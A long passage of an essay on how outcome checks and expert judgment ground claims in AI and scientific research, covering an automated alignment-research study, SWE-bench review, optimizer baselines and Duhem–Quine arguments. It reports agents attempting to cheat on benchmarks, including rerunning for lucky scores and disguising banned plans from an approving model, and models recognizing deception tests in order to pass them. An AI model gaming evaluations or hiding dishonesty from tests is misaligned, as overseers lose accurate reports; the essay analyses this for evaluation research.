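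Some of the apparent false approvals may have been reasonable. The ICLR reviewers read complete papers, so they may have marked some down for problems in the results that nobody could have seen in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the labels contain errors, but these are unlikely to account for a rate that high. The newest of the twelve models date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

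### Experts as labelers and as auditors

TASTE and SoundnessBench score models against people's opinions, whereas *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate people's judgments were. The researchers asked specialists to decide whether the scientific literature supported individual sentences in long AI-written reports on the specialists' own subjects. Among these sentences, they hid 143 whose answers they already knew. They had planted an error in 120 of the 143, for example by reversing a cause and its effect or dropping an important qualification.

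The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they still judged only 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly. Only 23 of those sentences were accurate, so at most 23 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were rejections of accurate sentences. In the other mistakes, at least 33, they accepted planted errors.

The team then had an AI agent check the same sentences. Where the agent disagreed with the specialist, it had to supply evidence and an explanation. The specialist compared these with the original reasoning and decided whether to change the label. The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the research, explains that someone who starts from scratch has to find and interpret the evidence, while an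 auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

The agent was right about 73% of the time in the first round. The specialists ended up at 80.4%, more accurate than either had been alone, so they weren't just copying the agent. When the agent disputed a correct label, the specialists gave in about one time in six. However, these agents were trying to get the answer right, and an agent trying to mislead might have persuaded the specialists more often.

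Auditing did not correct mistakes that the specialist and the agent shared. In the first round, both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden sentences, and the specialist corrected none of them. The later gains came with better agents, which found evidence that earlier ones had missed. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same sentences again.

### Improving judgment without an outcome

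Reviewers need different help depending on why they disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In about a third, a researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both researchers found the text confusing. Evidence or clearer writing can fix problems like these, and evidence did fix many of the DeepFact specialists' mistakes.

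Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Two well-informed people can still disagree about that after an hour of discussion, and an experiment would do more to settle it. In 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality. No experiment can settle how much novelty should count, so whoever runs the review has to choose the weights and write them into the rubric.

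Letting reviewers say that they are unsure also makes the remaining verdicts more reliable. At NeurIPS, area chairs could mark a decision as one they would be willing to change. Counting these borderline decisions as compatible with the other committee's lowers the rate of conflict from 23.0% to 16.0%. Benchmark designers can leave out doubtful cases, but a company must still decide whether a model is safe to release when its reviewers are unsure.

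Hidden cases with known answers show how often human reviewers and model graders are wrong, which agreement alone can't show. But someone has to invent the errors, so reviewers who catch all of them may still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant. Other researchers compare judgments with later events. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) used citations, and *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used the results of experiments that models designed. The best model beat the human experts on *TasteVal*.

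The three researchers who reviewed conversations for signs of deception disagreed partly about whether evasion counts as deception. Reading another 200 conversations wouldn't resolve that. The team could decide in advance that dodging a direct question counts, and ask the reviewers to mark each place where the model did it. The reviewers might still disagree about some of the marks, but they could point to the line in question.

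## Judgments hidden inside outcome checks

When reviewers decide that evasion counts as deception, the decision is visible in their instructions. The car-seller benchmark depends on similar decisions, but they are easier to miss because a program does the counting.

Even when the counting program works perfectly, the result depends on the team's choices. The training method passed because it cut the number of lies from 240 to 90, and the team had asked for a cut of half. If the team had asked for fewer than 50 lies, the same method would have failed. The training would also look much less impressive if adding "answer honestly" to the untrained model's instructions were enough to cut the count to 100. The team also chose sales as the subject rather than, say, medical advice, and chose to match multiple-choice answers rather than have a model grade open conversation. If it trained five versions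 and reported only the best, readers would see only the 90.

### Agents that fix alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can find training methods that fix known alignment failures. They argue that this kind of alignment research is comparatively safe to automate. Bowkis and colleagues had warned that automated research might look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. But in this work, according to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper more carefully refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment".

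The ten failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is processing). For each failure, the researchers picked one small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, three to five benchmarks on which the agents were to improve the model's scores, and a held-out benchmark that the agents never learned about.

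Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write up a method, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it. The agents knew the names of the target benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and they could not use a stronger model to write training data.

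A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, much like the "performance gap recovered" in Anthropic's earlier experiment. Scores rose on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then ran audits with Petri, a tool that uses an auditing model and a judge model in the way Leike described. In these audits, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

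Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people closed 20%. However, the agents had a large advantage because they could see their scores and try again, while the people never found out how their ideas did. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

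### Counting the judgments

Chen and colleagues report their choices in unusual detail, which makes it possible to see how much depended on them.

They defined deception as stating something under pressure that the model privately knows to be false. They treated lying on instruction as a different mechanism, and required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the others. The held-out results therefore show that the methods work on new material of roughly the same kind, but not whether they reduce other kinds of deception.

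The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. In one extra experiment, a team of agents tried to improve a model's score on only one prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, so a researcher who had picked only that one would have reported a success. But the same method closed just 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

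People decided which benchmarks were good enough to use by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate. They checked that the answer key was right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. This would catch a badly broken benchmark but could easily miss a smaller problem. If the answer key is wrong for one example in 20, a random sample of 25 examples has a 28% chance of containing no wrong answers.

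Some of the benchmarks score answers by a fixed rule, such as whether they match the correct option. Others are judgment-grounded because they use a model to grade single answers or whole conversations.

Chen and colleagues also had to decide how to combine the scores. They used the geometric mean to stop agents from neglecting a difficult benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, is 40%. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero. When they later set agents to work on ten failures at once, this rule would have given zero to any method that left a single failure unchanged, so they switched to one that gives partial credit.

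A method also had to preserve the model's general abilities. A trained model failed the capability gate only if its 95% confidence interval on one of three tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, its score would have to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all of them, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the gate rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

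A more usual statistical test checks whether the difference between the two scores is larger than chance would explain. Its cutoff would be lower by a factor of about √2, or roughly 8 to 9 points, so those five methods would probably have failed. It would also have rejected more harmless methods by chance. Neither rule is obviously correct, but the choice between them could have changed half of the headline results.

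A different gate had an even larger effect in a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method reached 48 points, but the researchers' rules disqualified it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best method that passed reached 22. This judgment was probably right, since a model that refuses everything would look very safe.

In the main experiments on small models, Chen and colleagues never used the Petri audit to choose between methods, so it is valuable evidence. But it relies entirely on judgment, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and scored the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. In three-turn audits for deception, the average fell from 7.5 for the untrained model to about 5.7 for the winning method. That is just over a quarter of the way to a perfect score, whereas the agents had closed more than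 80% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. The scales aren't equivalent, because one bad moment determines the audit score for a whole conversation, but the two figures still give very different impressions of the progress.

The most realistic experiment took its alignment score from a Petri audit instead of public benchmarks. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the audit, close to the 72% of the model Anthropic released. As in the week-long run, the agents were trying to raise the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

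Even the count of cheating attempts came from model graders. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' logs and rated their suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, reviewed the cases rated 4 or 5 and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. An agent that considered cheating but decided against it got a 3, so it isn't in the count. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to disguise a banned plan from the model that approved proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, through a lucky rerun, and none became a reported method.

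The blog's claim about objective benchmarks is therefore right for scores that follow a fixed rule, which an agent could not improve by writing a persuasive paper. The graded benchmarks and the audits still rely on a fallible judge, but it is a model instead of a human. People also chose what to measure, a job the paper explicitly leaves to them, and they may not do it well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three similar projects at the organization Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics agents try to improve often miss the spirit of the alignment question.

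### Proving the wrong theorem

Formal mathematics has far fewer hidden judgments, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind. A proof kernel, if it has no faults, establishes only that the proof is a valid proof of the formal statement.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone translating it into Lean leaves out the word "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel would correctly accept a short disproof, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem. Other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. If its assumptions require a number to be both above 5 and below 3, no such number exists, and the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion about it. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*,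 a university lecture, calls the match between the formal and intended statements "faithfulness" and treats it as a separate problem from finding a proof.

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) listed contradictory assumptions as one way an AI-written proof could mislead people, though such tricks had been rare until then. Programs such as Comparator can check that a proof establishes an agreed statement and not an altered one. But a trusted person has to write that statement first, and Rute pointed out that it may be wrong too. Timothy Chow replied that the problem is more manageable for a famous conjecture than for an obscure lemma in a new paper. Many experts will examine the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, but the lemma may have only one referee, who may not know Lean.

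Sometimes a problem has several faithful statements, and people can confuse one with another. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the official version of the prize problem about them accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, there is no outside force on the fluid and its motion always stays smooth. In C and D, an outside force is allowed and the motion can break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved C and D and published a version in Lean. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without a force. Checking the Lean proof again would therefore not show whether a fluid's motion can break down without one.

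OpenAI's formalization took 17 hours. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook used an old rule of thumb to estimate that people would have needed about 132,800 hours. A commenter on Cook's post observed that when proofs take little effort to produce, people still have to decide whether they wrote down the right statement, but deciding becomes easier. A mathematician can ask for proofs of simple consequences of a formal statement and see whether any look wrong. This check would reveal the missing "positive" in Fermat's theorem almost immediately.

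### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark that Epoch AI describes as 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a fix, and the bug counts as resolved if the fix passes the project's tests. The projects' maintainers ask for more than passing tests before they merge a fix into the project.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written each one (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejected fixes were just badly written, while others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the bug.

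The adjustment is another hidden judgment. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. The average gap between the tests and the maintainers was 24 percentage points with the adjustment and 35 without it. The adjustment seems fair, because reviewers who reject a third of good human work will reject some good AI work too.

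METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected fix. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, which the company selected because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct code. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of the 27 bugs where they checked, but the sample was small and may not have included the correct fixes that some tests would reject.

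### Faster optimizers and slow baselines

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Most developers of language models have used one called AdamW, and researchers have repeatedly announced replacements that train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. To check a replacement, researchers train one model with each optimizer and see which needs less text to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. This check is among the most objective in AI research.

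Suppose the new optimizer needs 5 billion words and AdamW needs 10 billion, so the new one is twice as fast. But if better settings bring AdamW's total down to 5.5 billion words, the new optimizer is only 1.1 times as fast. Both comparisons accurately describe what happened.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that this had happened. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing just the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. When the team carefully tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

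In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) soon disputed the shrinking advantage, arguing that settings which suit a small model have to change in a particular way as the model grows. With their scaling rules, three newer optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong. They also explained that these comparisons are delicate because a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the estimated computing power needed.

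The newer optimizers do now seem to be better. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, got a 20–30% speedup on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters by changing how training controls the size of the parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) found that two of the newer optimizers consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters.

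There may be no single best optimizer, however. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares optimizers at different batch sizes, the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model. KL-SOAP-H had the lowest loss at a batch size of 128,000, and ShampooH had the lowest at 2 million. At 1 million they were almost tied, with losses of 3.2962 and 3.2965. The choice of batch size may well determine which optimizer comes out ahead in a comparison.

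### Judgments made in the open

A defender of outcome checks could accept all of this and still prefer them to expert review. A benchmark designer makes a judgment once and publishes it, so other people can reuse or dispute it, whereas a reviewer forms a new opinion of every paper, often for reasons nobody else can examine.

The optimizer dispute supports this reply. Wen and colleagues could identify the weak baseline because earlier researchers had published their settings, and Qiu and colleagues could challenge the new results for the same reason. Each side ran more experiments instead of appealing to its own expertise. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends that optimizer papers report how much each optimizer was tuned and whether the baseline was tuned comparably, which would make such problems easier to spot. OpenAI likewise found faults in SWE-bench Verified by examining its tests.

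This works only if researchers disclose the choice and someone else has the resources to try a different one. The capability gate in Chen and colleagues' study meets both conditions, since anyone can apply a stricter cutoff to the published scores. Repeating a training run on trillions of words is much harder. It also helps if researchers make the choice before they see the results. If they choose a cutoff afterwards, they may pick it because it lets their favored method pass, even if they disclose it.

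Reusing a baseline can also spread its errors. Several papers copied the same poorly tuned version of AdamW, so they all had the same error, whereas even careless reviewers might have made different ones. The papers' agreement was therefore weak evidence that the new optimizers were twice as fast.

The reply is weakest for model graders. Choosing Claude Sonnet 4.6 and writing its rubric is a single public decision, but the model then judges every conversation separately. With the same grader and rubric, a training method could improve the score by making a model sound more honest without making it more honest.

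It also matters whether the critics agree on what to measure. Everyone in the optimizer dispute wanted a lower loss for less computation, so better experiments could narrow their disagreement. Someone who thinks the deception benchmarks leave out an important kind of deception can build another benchmark, but running both won't settle which one measures deception better.

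## Whether any observation can test a claim on its own

Suppose everyone accepts the car-seller benchmark as a fair measure of deception, and a new training method leaves the number of lies unchanged. The method may not work, but it's also possible that the training run crashed halfway or that the program loaded the old model by mistake. The team expected fewer lies only because it assumed that the method worked and that nothing else had gone wrong. From the count alone, the team can tell that at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which one.

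Philosophers of science call the extra premises auxiliary assumptions. If every test needs them, someone has to decide what each result means, so outcome checks may seem to depend on judgment.

### Duhem's problem

In *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis on its own. A hypothesis implies a prediction only when physicists combine it with auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis might still be true and at least one assumption false.

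One of Duhem's examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarized light, which vibrates in a particular direction. F. E. Neumann had a hypothesis about which direction. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam crossing its own reflection should produce alternating dark and bright bands. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the light's vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep Neumann's hypothesis if they assumed that brightness depended on potential energy instead.

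Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is at fault from symptoms that affect the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Physicists also cannot prove a hypothesis by refuting its rival. In Newton's theory, light consists of tiny projectiles that travel faster in water than in air, while in the rival theory, light is a wave that travels more slowly in water. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, and many people thought this proved the wave theory. Duhem disagreed, because the result counted against Newton's whole system of optics and physicists could probably have built another projectile theory to fit it. Light might also have been something neither side had imagined. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that it could be an electrical disturbance.

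Duhem still thought there were limits on what physicists could reasonably believe. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the projectile theory for years by repeatedly correcting it, but he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. He could have held out without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that doing so would have shown a lack of "good sense". Joy (1979) likewise argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that Duhem's position does not imply that people can save any hypothesis by adjusting something else.

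Duhem's appeal to good sense is awkward for anyone who wants outcomes to replace judgment. He admitted that good sense is vague and that some people see the answer sooner than others, and both could also be said of expert review.

### Quine's larger claim

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the argument from physics to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic. In his view, people can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone could even dismiss a conflicting observation as a hallucination. He also thought any statement could be revised, and some physicists had proposed giving up a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics. Gillies treats Duhem's and Quine's claims as separate theses, although philosophers often refer to them together as the Duhem–Quine thesis.

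When Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, either the conjecture was false or something was wrong with Lean. A short proof of "False" followed, which meant that Lean's result could not be trusted. In principle, the axioms of mathematics could have been contradictory, and Quine would have let mathematicians consider revising them. The developers looked at Lean's kernel first and found the bug, a missing check.

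Quine would have expected this, because he thought people prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible. If someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street walks down it and sees none, they will give up that belief before they question physics. Quine therefore accepted that some statements are more closely tied to particular observations than others, but he insisted that they differ only in degree.

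### What observers see

The observations themselves can also be disputed. In *Patterns of Discovery*, Hanson (1965) imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believed that the sun circles the earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Hanson argued that the difference is in the seeing itself and not in a later interpretation, because what each man knows is already part of how he sees. He called seeing "theory-laden". In another example, two biologists look at the same stained cell, and one sees an organ of the cell where the other sees a clot left by the stain.

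Thomas Kuhn, in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, drew on an experiment with altered playing cards, such as a red six of spades. People who saw the cards briefly took them for ordinary ones. Once they knew that altered cards existed, they recognized them whenever they saw them long enough to identify any card at all.

This is a serious problem for researchers who read conversations for signs of deception, since a reader who expects evasion may see it in a clumsy but honest answer. It matters less for a program that checks whether two multiple-choice answers match. Hanson accepted that Tycho and Kepler would draw the same yellow-white disc above the same horizon, and the program only has to compare records that simple. Woodward (1989) points out that disputes over whether an effect is real usually concern uncontrolled influences or faulty analysis, and less often what somebody saw.

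Researchers can also test observers. In the 1920s, laboratories in Cambridge and Vienna disagreed about experiments in which people counted faint flashes made by particles. The Cambridge researchers found that the Vienna observers kept reporting flashes even when a shield completely blocked the supposed source (Bogen and Woodward, 1988, *Saving the Phenomena*). This showed that the counts were unreliable, and it didn't require a theory of human vision.

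### The experimenter's regress

That test worked because everyone knew there should be no flashes behind the shield, but sometimes researchers don't know what a working instrument should show. In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber reported that his detectors, large metal bars, had picked up gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. This could mean that there were no waves strong enough to detect, or that their detectors were poor.

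Harry Collins, a sociologist who began studying these physicists in 1972, named this problem the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether the waves are there, but they can't tell whether a detector is good without knowing whether it gives the right answer about the waves. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, recalls his original conclusion that repeating an experiment cannot settle whether an effect is real, because nobody can be sure that the repetition was done competently. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, summarizes Collins's view as being that physicists escape the circle through an agreement that comes from outside the experiment.

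Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that physicists can calibrate an instrument by checking that it responds correctly to a signal they already understand, such as an electrical pulse sent into a gravitational-wave detector. Collins answers, on a Cardiff University page about his research, that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept this kind of calibration. Calibrating with a pulse requires the further assumption that the detector responds to electrical pulses and gravitational waves in the same way.

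But the critics had other evidence. Weber had reported signals arriving at two detectors at the same time, but the laboratories had recorded the data four hours apart. A method that finds simultaneous signals in such data is probably finding noise, and people can recognize this whatever they think about gravitational waves. According to Nautilus, physicists had agreed by 1975 that Weber had not substantiated his claim. Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about this case, although Collins identified a real weakness in calibration.

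Research on deception has the same weakness. Researchers could calibrate the car-seller benchmark by training a model to lie and checking that the benchmark detects its lies. But they would then have to assume that these lies resemble those of a model that learned to deceive on its own.

### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward offer a broader reason to think that researchers can check their evidence without settling every theoretical question. They distinguish data, the individual records an experiment produces, from phenomena, the stable facts that researchers use data to detect. A thermometer gives slightly different readings each time a sample of lead melts. The readings are data, and the melting point, about 327.5°C, is a phenomenon. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, researchers can get a good estimate of the melting point by averaging the readings,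 without explaining why one reading differs from another.

Their main example is the search for weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction, at the physics laboratory CERN. Out of about 290,000 photographs, roughly 100 seemed to show one. But stray neutrons could leave the same tracks, and physicists could not calculate from theory how many neutrons there were, so they made several rough estimates by different methods. Each was open to doubt, but together they suggested there were too few neutrons to explain all of these photographs. The physicists also expected neutrons to strike mostly near the walls of the chamber, but the tracks were spread fairly evenly through most of it.

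A similar check would help with the car-seller benchmark. The benchmark treats mismatched answers as data about a phenomenon, the tendency to deceive, but a model that answers carelessly will also give mismatched answers. Without knowing why models deceive, the team could ask the direct question twice, leaving out the story about selling a car, and count how often the answer changes. If it changes for 60 of the 1,000 documents, many of the 90 "lies" after training may be ordinary inconsistency.

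Bogen and Woodward claim that theories typically do not predict data. In *Making contact with observations* (2010), Ioannis Votsis objects that they forget Duhem's point, since theories do predict data once researchers add suitable auxiliary assumptions. He may be right about prediction, but this barely weakens the argument about reliability. The CERN physicists still needed auxiliary assumptions, but they chose ones they could check in more than one way.

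### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Another approach to Duhem's problem uses Bayes's theorem to calculate how much a failed prediction should reduce confidence in each assumption. People start with a probability for each hypothesis, then raise the probabilities of the hypotheses that made the observed result more likely.

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this to a puzzle about the moon, whose motion seemed to be gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained the effect, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

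Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this was rational. He supposes that an astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, and treated the two as independent. If both were true, the observed result could not happen. If only the theory was false, the result had some small probability x, because few rival theories predicted anything like it. If the auxiliary assumption was false, the result had probability 50x, whether or not the theory was true.

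There are then three ways to get the result:

- Theory true, auxiliary false: 0.9 × 0.4 × 50x = 18x
- Theory false, auxiliary true: 0.1 × 0.6 × x = 0.06x
- Both false: 0.1 × 0.4 × 50x = 2x

The total is 20.06x. Newton's theory is true only in the first case, so its new probability is 18/20.06, or about 0.897. The auxiliary assumption is true only in the second case, so its new probability is 0.06/20.06, or about 0.003.

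Dorling found that the starting probabilities mattered less than he had expected. The result depends much more on whether rival theories could explain the observation. The last row below changes that assumption, making the result equally likely in all three cases:

| Assumptions | Newton's theory, before and after | Auxiliary assumption, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dorling's original numbers | 0.90 → 0.897 | 0.60 → 0.003 |
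| Starting probabilities swapped | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.90 → 0.067 |
| Rivals explain the result equally well | 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.13 |

Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that this describes how someone with certain beliefs would divide the blame, but doesn't show that the beliefs are justified. If an astronomer swapped all of Dorling's numbers between the theory and the auxiliary assumption, the blame would fall on Newton's theory. She also thinks that 0.003 reflects far too much confidence. The failed prediction gave astronomers a reason not to blame Newton yet, but they needed separate evidence before they could blame tidal friction.

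### Severe tests

Mayo instead proposes testing the auxiliary assumptions themselves. Under her definition, quoted in The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. Researchers have to use such tests to rule out errors in the auxiliary assumptions before they blame a hypothesis for a failed prediction.

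Her example is the 1919 solar eclipse, when astronomers measured how much the sun's gravity bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington, who believed Einstein, argued that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror in the equipment. Scientists who preferred Newton's theory were suspicious, and Eddington's confidence in Einstein did not persuade them. People who disagreed about gravity could still assess the relevant evidence, which was a detailed analysis of the data that pointed to the mirror.

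Severe testing suits narrow claims better than broad ones. It is fairly easy to design a test that would reveal a distorted mirror, but a severe test of "this model never deceives anyone" would have to catch almost every way a model might deceive, including ways nobody has thought of.

### When a model passes a deception test

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model is honest, and think it equally likely to be honest or dishonest. An honest model always passes their test. A dishonest model behaves well and passes if it recognizes the test, and otherwise fails. Let *a* be the probability that a dishonest model does not recognize the test.

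If the model passes, Bayes's theorem gives

P(honest | pass) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − a)) = 1/(2 − a)

The program reports the same pass whatever the value of *a*, but how much evidence of honesty that pass provides depends on *a*. If 100 honest models and 100 dishonest ones take the test and *a* is 0.95, all the honest models pass and so do five dishonest ones, so the probability that a passing model is honest is 100/105, or about 0.95. If *a* is 0.5, 50 dishonest models pass and the probability falls to 100/150, or about 0.67. If dishonest models always recognize the test, *a* is 0 and a pass provides no evidence.

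In Mayo's terms, *a* is the severity of the test, the probability that the model would have failed if the claim of honesty were false. Both approaches therefore require researchers to find out *a*. They differ over the starting odds, which can matter a lot. If *a* is 0.95, someone who began with a 10% probability that the model was honest would end at about 69% after it passed.

Repeating the test helps if a dishonest model has an independent chance of recognizing it each time. If *a* is 0.5, such a model will pass ten tests in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so ten passes are strong evidence of honesty. But if half of dishonest models always recognize this kind of test and the other half never do, the probability of honesty after ten passes is 0.67, the same as after one.

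A failure seems more decisive than a pass, since only dishonest models fail in this example. But in a real test, an honest model might fail because it misunderstood a question, and the researchers would again have to work out which assumption was wrong.

Researchers can try to measure how often models recognize tests, so they don't have to guess *a*. But if they estimate it from models they trained to lie, Collins's objection to calibration applies, because a model that became dishonest in some other way might be better at spotting tests.

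### Grounding as a matter of degree

Duhem's argument applies to what researchers infer from the result of an outcome check, not to the result itself. An example is the step from 90 mismatched answers to a claim about deception. How firmly an outcome supports a claim therefore depends on how many auxiliary assumptions the inference needs and whether researchers can test each one separately.

The number of assumptions behind a claim matters because small doubts add up. If a claim depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60%. But people can count the same assumptions as five or fifty, depending on how finely they divide them, so the count alone means little. It is usually more useful to ask which assumptions someone could check without first deciding whether the claim is true.

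By this standard, a proof kernel gives very firm support to the claim that a formal statement follows from the axioms. The main assumption is that the kernel and the computer work correctly, which people can test by using another kernel on another machine. A binding assay requires more assumptions, but its controls test several of them. The deception benchmark also requires assuming that the model doesn't recognize the test and that it behaves in stories about selling cars much as it does elsewhere. Researchers can partly check whether the behavior is similar elsewhere by trying other settings. Checking whether the model recognized the test is harder, since a model that hides its dishonesty may also hide that it recognized the test.

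Expert review also relies on auxiliary assumptions, mainly that the reviewers can recognize good work. A panel that reliably catches planted errors might support a claim better than an uncalibrated benchmark.

Testing an auxiliary assumption requires further auxiliary assumptions, as Quine could reply, but these can differ from the ones behind the original test. Bogen and Woodward note that biologists trusted microscopes before anyone properly understood how the instruments worked, partly because biologists could look for the same structure with different stains or with none. A stain might create a false structure, but it could not have created one that also appeared in an unstained cell.

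## Cost, delay and noise in checking

Testing an auxiliary assumption takes work, whether that means staining more cells, retraining a model or asking more reviewers. People often picture outcome checks as quick and exact, and judgment as slow and unreliable. In fact, how a check is grounded says little about its cost, its delay or its noise, which is the chance variation in its results. Every combination exists:

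| | Outcome-grounded | Judgment-grounded |
|---|---|---|
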